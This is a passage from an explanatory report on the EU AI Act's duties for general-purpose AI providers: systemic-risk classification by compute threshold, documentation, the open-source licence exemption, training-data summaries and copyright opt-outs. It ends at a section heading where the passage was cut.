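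The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so a model among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the group of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable AI. This is reasonable for some risks, such as convincing fake emails, which people can learn to distrust. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because a competitor has released a better one.

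### From banks to platforms to models

The term "systemic risk" comes from financial supervision. Banks lend to one another, and when one fails, worried customers may withdraw their money from others. After the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 spread losses and panic across the global financial system, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board. Its founding regulation of 2010 defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has published a list of globally important banks, which have to hold extra capital. The criteria include a bank's size, its links to other institutions and how easily others could replace it. A bank is thus systemic because of its position in a network, and supervisors mainly worry that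 it will fail.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, applied the idea to services with very large audiences. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess four groups of systemic risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
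- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, children and people's well-being, including gender-based violence.

The law does not define systemic risk. A platform, unlike a bank, can cause systemic harm while working as its owner intended, for instance when its recommendations spread a false rumour to millions of people.

The AI Act replaced audience size with capability as the main test and applied it to models rather than companies or services, so the law can require action before a model has any users. The Act keeps the older idea of contagion by requiring that a systemic risk be able to spread across the value chain.

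### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

*Article 51* contains both the capability test and the compute threshold. In 2024, the European Commission estimated that training a model at this threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

The formula from the previous section shows which side of the threshold a model falls on. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, released models of roughly the following two sizes in 2024. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

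6 x (70 x 10^9) x (15 x 10^12) = 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP

This is about 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is:

6 x (405 x 10^9) x (15.6 x 10^12) = 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

The larger model is almost four times over the threshold. The smaller one would reach it after about 24 trillion tokens.

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider can challenge the presumption. A model below the threshold can also have such capabilities, but the Act and the Guidelines differ on whether its provider must notify the European Commission. Article 52 requires notification for any model with high-impact capabilities, however much compute it used. In the Guidelines, the Commission recognises only two triggers until it adopts further criteria: exceeding 10^25 FLOP and making a large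 enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that matched the most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP could therefore follow the Guidelines without ever notifying the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

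- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training dataset, measured for example in tokens;
- the compute used for training, or a combination of other indicators such as its estimated cost, duration or energy consumption;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use;
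- its reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a pass mark. A model with 10,000 business users has high reach, but that alone does not oblige the European Commission to designate it. A model also does not have to meet every criterion. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model working as an AI agent, able to run commands, search the internet and correct its own mistakes over many hours, may do more harm than a larger one that only answers questions. The Commission can amend the annex through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

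The law covers capable models trained with less compute than the threshold mainly through designation, but the Commission has to notice these models first. The AI Office can hardly test every new model, and a developer below the threshold may not have told it that the model exists.

### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. The Guidelines expect developers to estimate total training compute before they start the main training run, since they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. If a company settles on 2 March on a plan to train the 405-billion-parameter model, it has until 16 March to notify the Commission, even if training has not started and the release is a year away.

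The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 x 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company calculated it.

This early warning is one of the main advantages of using compute. A company can't test a finished model before training it, but it can calculate how much compute the planned training will use. The AI Office can then ask about safeguards while the developer still has time to change them.

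### Challenging the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most obvious argument is that the model exceeds the compute threshold but is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

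Safeguards do not exempt a model from classification. A company cannot avoid classification by promising that its chatbot will refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, because the underlying model still has the capability. The company can use those refusals as part of the risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to its file. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. The date on which they start or stop depends on what happened:

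| Event | Effect on the duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| The model meets the capability condition | They apply from that moment, even if the provider challenges the classification |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | They apply from when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | They apply once the Commission informs the provider |
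| The Commission accepts the provider's challenge | They end once the Commission informs the provider |

Even after accepting a provider's challenge, the Commission can still designate the model later. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the original information was wrong or incomplete. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but must present objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

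The wording on challenges closely follows the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large "gatekeeper" platforms. That law also lets companies that meet its numerical thresholds argue that it should not apply to them, and its record suggests that a challenge can succeed. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services although they met the thresholds. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. AI developers may find it harder to make their case, because they often have to forecast what an unfinished model will be able to do.

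### What the public knows so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no deadline. There is no sign that the Commission has published the list, any decision designating a model or accepting a challenge, or a notification for a named model. The AI Office has received information from developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, so it presumably knows far more than it has disclosed.

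Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report. This gives a rough idea of how many companies are involved, though each may have several models.

The missing list is also a problem for downstream companies. The recruitment agency in the running example faces different rules for fine-tuning a model depending on whether the original model poses systemic risk. Without a list, it has to ask the developer or guess from published estimates of training compute.

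### Does compute still identify the most advanced models?

The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Most of them could not be among the most advanced models, so the presumption would increasingly cover models that do not fit the definition it is meant to represent.

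At the same time, models below the threshold have become more capable. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate had continued for the three years after December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold, the calculation would be:

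36 months / 8 months = 4.5 halvings

10^25 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 x 10^23 FLOP

A developer would then need less than a twentieth of the original compute to get the same performance. Over the full range of halving times, the compute needed varies from about 7 x 10^22 to 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP. The exact figure means little, because the study measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to their ability to do dangerous things. But even at the slowest rate in the range, the equivalent model would fall well below the threshold.

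In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, another model with 70 billion parameters, and said it performed about as well as the company's 405-billion-parameter model from earlier that year. By the calculation above, the smaller model is below the threshold and the larger one is nearly four times over it. Meta was describing its own product, and similar benchmark scores do not prove that two models are equally dangerous. Still, it is hard to see why only the older model should need a systemic-risk assessment.

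Distilling a larger model into a small one can produce the same result, since the larger model's training does not count towards the small one's total.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that earn good scores, complicates the picture further. This compute does count towards the total, but a little of it can make a large difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its main training run took about:

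6 x (37 x 10^9) x (14.8 x 10^12) = 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of its base model trained further with reinforcement learning. In the company's own tests, R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training cost $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the base model. R1 was thus close to the most advanced models in those subjects, although it was trained with only about a third of the threshold compute.

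The threshold also excludes the compute used to run a model after training. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when another program picked the best of 1,000. The training compute was the same in all three cases. A developer's estimate of compute before training may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-funded user can later do with the model.

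Training compute also does not reliably show which models above the threshold are more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

### Keep, change or supplement the threshold?

The threshold can be defended even if compute does not measure danger accurately. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer attention, then using other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. A company can easily calculate compute before it trains a model, and large training runs are expensive enough that the filter excludes most small developers. The Act broadly follows this approach, because exceeding the threshold leads to an evaluation rather than a ban, and companies can challenge the presumption.

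This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, but a less convincing one for relying almost entirely on it. If the threshold catches a weak model, the provider has an incentive to get the mistake corrected, but the provider of a capable model that it misses has little reason to point this out, so correction depends on the Commission or the Scientific Panel. There is no public record of either kind of correction so far.

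*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed limit. It recommends thresholds that move with the field, combined with other indicators of risk. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload stable, but companies often keep their training compute secret, so a developer might not know where the threshold was. A moving threshold would still miss efficient models.

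Capability tests would address those models more directly. Article 51 already refers to "indicators and benchmarks", and the European Commission could add a rule that presumes high-impact capabilities above a certain score. However, the score would be available only after at least some training, developers could train specifically for the tests, and a test no longer distinguishes the leading models once most of them get nearly everything right. The Commission has said that its Joint Research Centre, which provides scientific advice, is studying what should count as a general-purpose AI model and related questions.

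None of this has changed the law so far. The AI Omnibus left Article 51 as it was, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act on the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It could do so by delegated act, without a new law. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three.

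Changing only the compute threshold would reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would release many ordinary models from the presumption, but it would also miss more efficient and capable ones. Lowering it enough to include DeepSeek's R1 would also cover many developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. Adding a capability test alongside the compute threshold could reduce both kinds of error, but the Commission would first have to decide which capabilities to test and what score is high enough.

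## What must every provider document, and what are open-source models excused from?

The first two duties in Article 53 require providers to keep a technical file, which the AI Office can ask to see, and to give a shorter set of information to companies that build on the model. Open-source developers are excused from both duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

### The technical file and the information for downstream providers

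The authorities use the technical file to check whether a provider has followed the law. For downstream providers, the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum they must receive:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence and its acceptable use policy;
- its release date and how the provider distributes it;
- its architecture, its number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
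- how it works with outside hardware and software, and what a company needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer curated it.

Annex XI, which governs the technical file, requires much of the same information. It also requires the developer to explain how it trained the model and obtained the data, why it made the main design choices, and how much compute and energy it used. A second part of the annex applies only to models with systemic risk.

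The Code's Transparency chapter combines these requirements in one questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories can complete it or record the same information in another way. Boxes beside each field show who may see the answer:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
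| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

The ranges are so wide that a customer of the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would learn only that it has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. Annex XII requires the number itself, so a provider that follows the form gives its customers slightly less than the text of the law requires. The Commission and the AI Board have still accepted the Code as adequate.

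The answers can also be short. The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on its training process. It has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 requires the technical file to include them, so a careful provider will record them separately.

Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep the documentation up to date and store old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. They must publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream providers know where to request information. They don't have to publish the documentation, though the Code encourages them to consider doing so.

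Providers must give the AI Office the file only if it asks, and national authorities must request it through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the authority strictly needs. A provider cannot refuse because the file contains trade secrets, but Article 78 requires the authorities to keep them confidential and protect them from hackers. Downstream providers have a weaker claim to information, because the duty to inform them does not override trade secret protection. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected providers to have already drafted their documentation when it made its first requests.

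### What a start-up can find out

Suppose the recruitment agency in the running example is a ten-employee start-up that pays for access to a large closed model. Its ranking tool is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes every final decision, as the Commission clarified in draft guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

The model's provider should give the start-up the information in the right-hand column without waiting for a request. The start-up will learn whether the provider forbids use in recruitment, how much text the model can read at once, and whether the training data came from web crawling, other companies' datasets or the provider's own users. It can also ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A signatory must normally answer within 14 days.

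If the provider refuses, the start-up can complain to the Commission, which opened a channel for this in July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a company to identify itself and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

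For a hiring tool, the most serious gap is information about bias. The developer must describe any methods it used to address bias in the training data, but only the authorities have a right to see that description. The start-up could argue that it needs the information to comply with the high-risk rules, and the developer could reply that it is a trade secret. The Code does not resolve this dispute. A national authority checking the tool could obtain the information through the AI Office, so it might know more about the model than the company responsible for the tool.

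The start-up also has no automatic right to know how much compute went into training a model, even though it needs that figure to apply the Commission's one-third rule if it wants to fine-tune the model.

The Open Data Institute argued in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that transparency rules need to give people the information they need to evaluate a system, much of it about data. More disclosure would help the start-up, but it would still have to run its own tests. For example, it could submit the same CV under different names and compare the rankings. It would learn more about discrimination in its tool from the results than from a 200-word description of how the developer filtered its data.

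### What the open-source exemption removes

The start-up could build on an openly released model instead. If that model qualifies for the exemption, its developer is excused from both documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, does not have to appoint an authorised representative there.

The legislators excused open-source models from some documentation duties to encourage research and innovation, and because they considered a model highly transparent if anyone can download its weights and read about its architecture and use. The copyright and training-data duties remain because published weights do not reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

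The transparency argument also does not justify exempting models with systemic risk, because an open model is easier than a closed one for outsiders to misuse as well as to inspect.

Some researchers think the open-source exemption does too little for them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns academics who publish models on the code-sharing site GitHub that an open licence frees them from only some of a provider's duties. It adds that computer scientists often struggle to license their work correctly.

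The start-up would still get some information about an open model. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. But the start-up could not demand further details, as it could from the provider of a closed model.

### Which licences count as free and open?

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) pointed out that the Act does not define "open source", which gives the Commission some room to interpret the term. In its Guidelines, the Commission treats a model as open source only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The licence may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms.

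The Apache 2.0 software licence passes this test. It allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and mainly requires users to keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released R1, also passes. R1 is below the compute threshold, so DeepSeek could claim the exemption unless the model counted as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

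Meta's Llama licence does not qualify for the open-source exemptions because the Commission specifically lists limits on the number of users as disqualifying. Under the Llama 3 terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* (2026), companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This limit disqualifies the licence even though very few companies are that large.

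The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, also bars developers, but not end users, in the EU from using the models, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. Meta cited regulatory uncertainty around the AI Act. The Guidelines allow a developer to verify who its users are but not to discriminate by country of origin, so this term would disqualify the licence even without the user limit. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, therefore cannot use the open-source exemption for these models.

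Licences that restrict harmful uses are harder to judge. *MusGO* (2025), a study of openness in music-generating AI, describes "Responsible AI Licenses", which forbid certain applications. The Commission accepts such terms if they address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights and are proportionate and non-discriminatory. It would probably accept a ban on using a model to develop weapons, but it would not accept a ban on all commercial use.

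The developer also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission counts the following as charging:

- letting academics use the model for free but making businesses pay;
- making users buy support or training before they can get the model;
- offering it only on the developer's own website, behind a fee or paid advertisements;
- collecting personal data in return for access, except where this serves only the model's security.

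A company can give a model away and sell technical support, plug-ins or a premium version, as long as people can still use the free model without them. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

### Openwashing

Critics accuse some companies of "openwashing", or marketing a system as open while withholding parts that others need in order to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) explains that published weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model or hold its developer to account.

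The exemption gave companies a possible reason to use the term "open source" loosely. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, suggested that this might explain why Meta called Llama open source. He then added a correction from Steve O'Grady that Meta had misused the term long before the AI Act, including for a software licence in 2017. Calling Llama open source now has no effect on Meta's duties, because the Commission looks at the terms of the licence.

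The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had asked for enforcement along these lines in a letter to the Commission published in April 2025. The letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), argued that Parliament had meant the exemption for AI that anyone could use, study, modify and share without restrictions on users or purposes. The Guidelines largely follow this approach to licences, but require developers to release less than the organisation's own definition of open-source AI does. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) explains that this definition covers the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Some advocates of open data consider even that too lax, according to *MusGO*, because a developer can describe its data without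 releasing it.

Studies support the critics' description of the market. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023. Weights and the code for running the models were open about as often as they were closed, but most developers kept their training data and safety evaluations closed. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched to compare claims of openness, called the Mistral 3 family "lightweight on openness", although Mistral had released it under Apache 2.0. A model can thus have a fully acceptable licence under the Guidelines while its developer discloses little about how it was made.

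Open-source developers can reasonably object to a stricter test. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* notes that open models help universities, public bodies and small companies use AI without depending on a proprietary supplier. Before the Guidelines came out, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warned that most open-weight models would lose the exemption if it required developers to release their data, which might discourage releases. The Commission's compromise works fairly well for the start-up, which mainly needs the weights and permission to use them. It is much less useful to researchers who want to know why the model favours some applicants.

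### Open weights above the threshold

Open models are no longer far behind closed ones. *AI Openness* (2026), a report by the British industry body OpenUK, traces their development from Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the report describes as challenging the best frontier model. According to Muto's *The EU Open Source Policy* (2026), the Commission wants more open development in Europe and published an Open Source Strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of its plans for technological sovereignty.

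If a company discovers that its closed model helps people attack hospitals' computer networks, it can add a filter or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, which might remove it from official download pages, but existing copies would still work. Their owners could also retrain them to remove any refusals the developer had built in.

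The Code's security rules require signatories to protect the weights of a model with systemic risk from theft, but only until they publish or securely delete them. Models less capable than one already available for download are also exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. One company can therefore relax the security requirements for many others by releasing a very capable model for download.

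*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that rules requiring developers to monitor or control how people use their models favour developers of closed models, because open-weight developers cannot see what happens after a download. This is a fair objection to duties that begin after release, but open-weight developers can test a model before release just as well as closed developers can. They have to be more cautious about the results because they cannot count on filters and account bans to reduce the risk later. A model that is safe enough to offer through an API could therefore be too dangerous to release as a download.

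## What must providers disclose about training data, and how must they respect copyright?

The other two duties in Article 53, the training-data summary and the copyright policy, apply to every provider, including open-source developers. The summary is the only document that Article 53 requires a provider to publish. According to Recital 107, it should help copyright holders and other people with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

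### What goes into the training-data summary

Providers must summarise their training data using a template that the AI Office issued on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. Providers can leave out material that a chatbot only looks up while answering a question.

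In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, states when it put the model on the EU market and when it last collected data, and describes the languages covered. It also ticks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, these are less than a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that one provider could use ten thousand times as much text as another and tick the same box.

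The second part covers the sources of the data:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset (over 3% of the public data of that type), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
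| Web pages scraped by the provider or on its behalf | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of website, and a list of the most-scraped domains |
| Users | Whether it trained on their data, and which of its services the data came from |
| Output of other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that it used, and information about other models |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description |

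In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Providers must list the 10% of domains (website addresses such as example.com) from which they scraped the most content. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company scraped 2 million domains, it would have to name 200,000 of them, while a small company would have to name only 1,000. The large company's list would probably include a newspaper with decades of articles online, but not an illustrator's website with a few dozen pictures, even if the company had copied every picture.

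The list also covers only websites scraped by the provider or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes large snapshots of the web that anyone can download, and the Commission treats these as public datasets. A company that trains on a snapshot must name it and link to it, but need not list the websites in it. The illustrator would have to search the snapshot herself, and even then might not know whether the company had filtered out her site before training.

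Providers must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the time the model goes on the market. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the changes are significant. For older models, which fall under the August 2027 deadline, providers may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the missing information with reasonable effort.

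### Who has published a summary?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not labelled as a summary. They gave each of the five documents a score of up to 242 points, covering transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on it).

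| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Two entries show how much the answers vary. SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that its data focused on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Where Microsoft's document should have stated whether the company had trained on public data, it contained this sentence:

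> "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information"

This doesn't answer the question or identify any data. But Microsoft first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

The high grades mainly show that the developers filled in the form well. They are weak evidence of how a company that does large-scale web crawling would complete the list of domains. Usefulness scores for scraped data did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, and Bria AI reported using only licensed data. Bielik, the only other labelled summary, scored 51% for usefulness on scraped data. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a low score does not by itself prove that a provider broke the law.

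In a March 2026 article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small teams could publish a summary, well-funded companies could too. Their point about effort is fair, but a developer that uses only licensed or public datasets also has less to hide. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. The 2027 deadline does not explain all the missing summaries, since many large developers had released updated models after August 2025. Some may have published summaries since, but according to Mondaq, the AI Office sent formal requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not.

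### Is the summary detailed enough?

Rightsholders object that the summary is too coarse to help them enforce their rights. An author who wants to sue a company or negotiate a licence usually needs evidence that the company copied a particular work, which a list of domains cannot provide. In February 2026, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs similarly found that opt-outs were often impractical and lacked the transparency needed to enforce them, according to Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright*.

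Developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret. A detailed list of training data could help competitors copy the mixture that made a model successful, and help rightsholders decide whom to sue. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the industry's growing secrecy to both concerns, but only the concern about competitors is a good reason for confidentiality.

The European Commission replies that the law requires a summary of training data that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". The Commission therefore lets companies keep the exact mixture of data secret and give very little information about licensed content, since the rightsholders already know about those contracts. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office can check whether a company filled in the template correctly,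 but it will not check whether the company used a particular work.

The Commission's answer fits the wording of the law better than its purpose. Requiring providers to answer a website owner's questions about that site would reveal little to competitors and would give the illustrator the information she needs. Without that requirement, she has to rely on the company's goodwill or go to court.

### Text and data mining, and the right to opt out

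Copying a protected work in the EU normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out. Under Article 4(3), rightsholders opt out by machine-readable means if the work is publicly available online.

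Legislators adopted the directive more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued over whether the exception covers the training of generative models. The question reached the EU's Court of Justice when Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on how to decide cases, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the Court leave the questions about training unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

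He still addressed them in case the judges disagreed. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thinks the exception generally covers training if the company has lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Exceptional cases might still fail copyright law's three-step test, which protects a work's normal commercial use and the rightsholder's legitimate interests. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when the article appeared on 30 November.

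If the Court adopts this view, a company will usually be allowed to train on lawfully accessible work without a licence unless the rightsholder has opted out. If the Court finds that the exception does not cover training, respecting opt-outs will not be enough.

Article 53 requires providers to respect these opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and the Code's Copyright chapter explains how signatories can do so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes clear that adhering to the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, so signatories can follow the chapter and still infringe copyright.

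### What the Copyright chapter requires

Signatories must put their copyright policy in writing, follow it and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of it. The other measures cover crawling, the model's output and complaints.

**Opt-outs.** Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. A newspaper can use it to block a company's training crawler while still allowing search engines. However, the file covers only the site that hosts it. If a blog reposts an illustrator's picture and allows crawlers, the robots.txt file on her own site does not protect that copy.

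An opt-out in the picture's metadata could stay with it when it is copied. Signatories must also respect such machine-readable opt-outs, but only if the method has been adopted by a standards organisation or is both technically workable and widely accepted. Copyright law may require more. A German court interpreted "machine-readable" broadly enough to include a statement in ordinary language, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025). A company that followed only robots.txt and recognised standards could therefore comply with the Code and still lose a copyright case. The Court of Justice has not settled what counts as machine-readable.

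Signatories to the Code must not bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have found to infringe copyright "persistently and repeatedly" on a commercial scale. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that the Code envisages an EU web page with lists of these sites.

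When the third draft came out in March 2025, the Swedish rights organisation Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. The final text still relies on such official recognition. A company that scraped an unlisted pirate site might not breach this commitment, but it would have trouble claiming lawful access under the copyright directive. The measures on opt-outs and piracy sites apply to crawling, so they do not directly cover a dataset compiled by someone else.

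**Infringing output.** Signatories must take technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright, and must ban infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models must tell users about this ban in the documentation. Earlier drafts did not include this documentation commitment, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*.

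A copyright policy that covers only crawling is risky, as a case in Munich shows. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, claimed that OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). The decision does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, but a provider that offers its model in Germany now has a strong reason to test whether the model can reproduce protected works.

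**Complaints.** Signatories must give rightsholders an electronic contact point and a way to submit complaints, and must deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time. They don't have to promise any particular remedy, such as paying the rightsholder or retraining the model.

### Does the copyright duty apply to training outside the EU?

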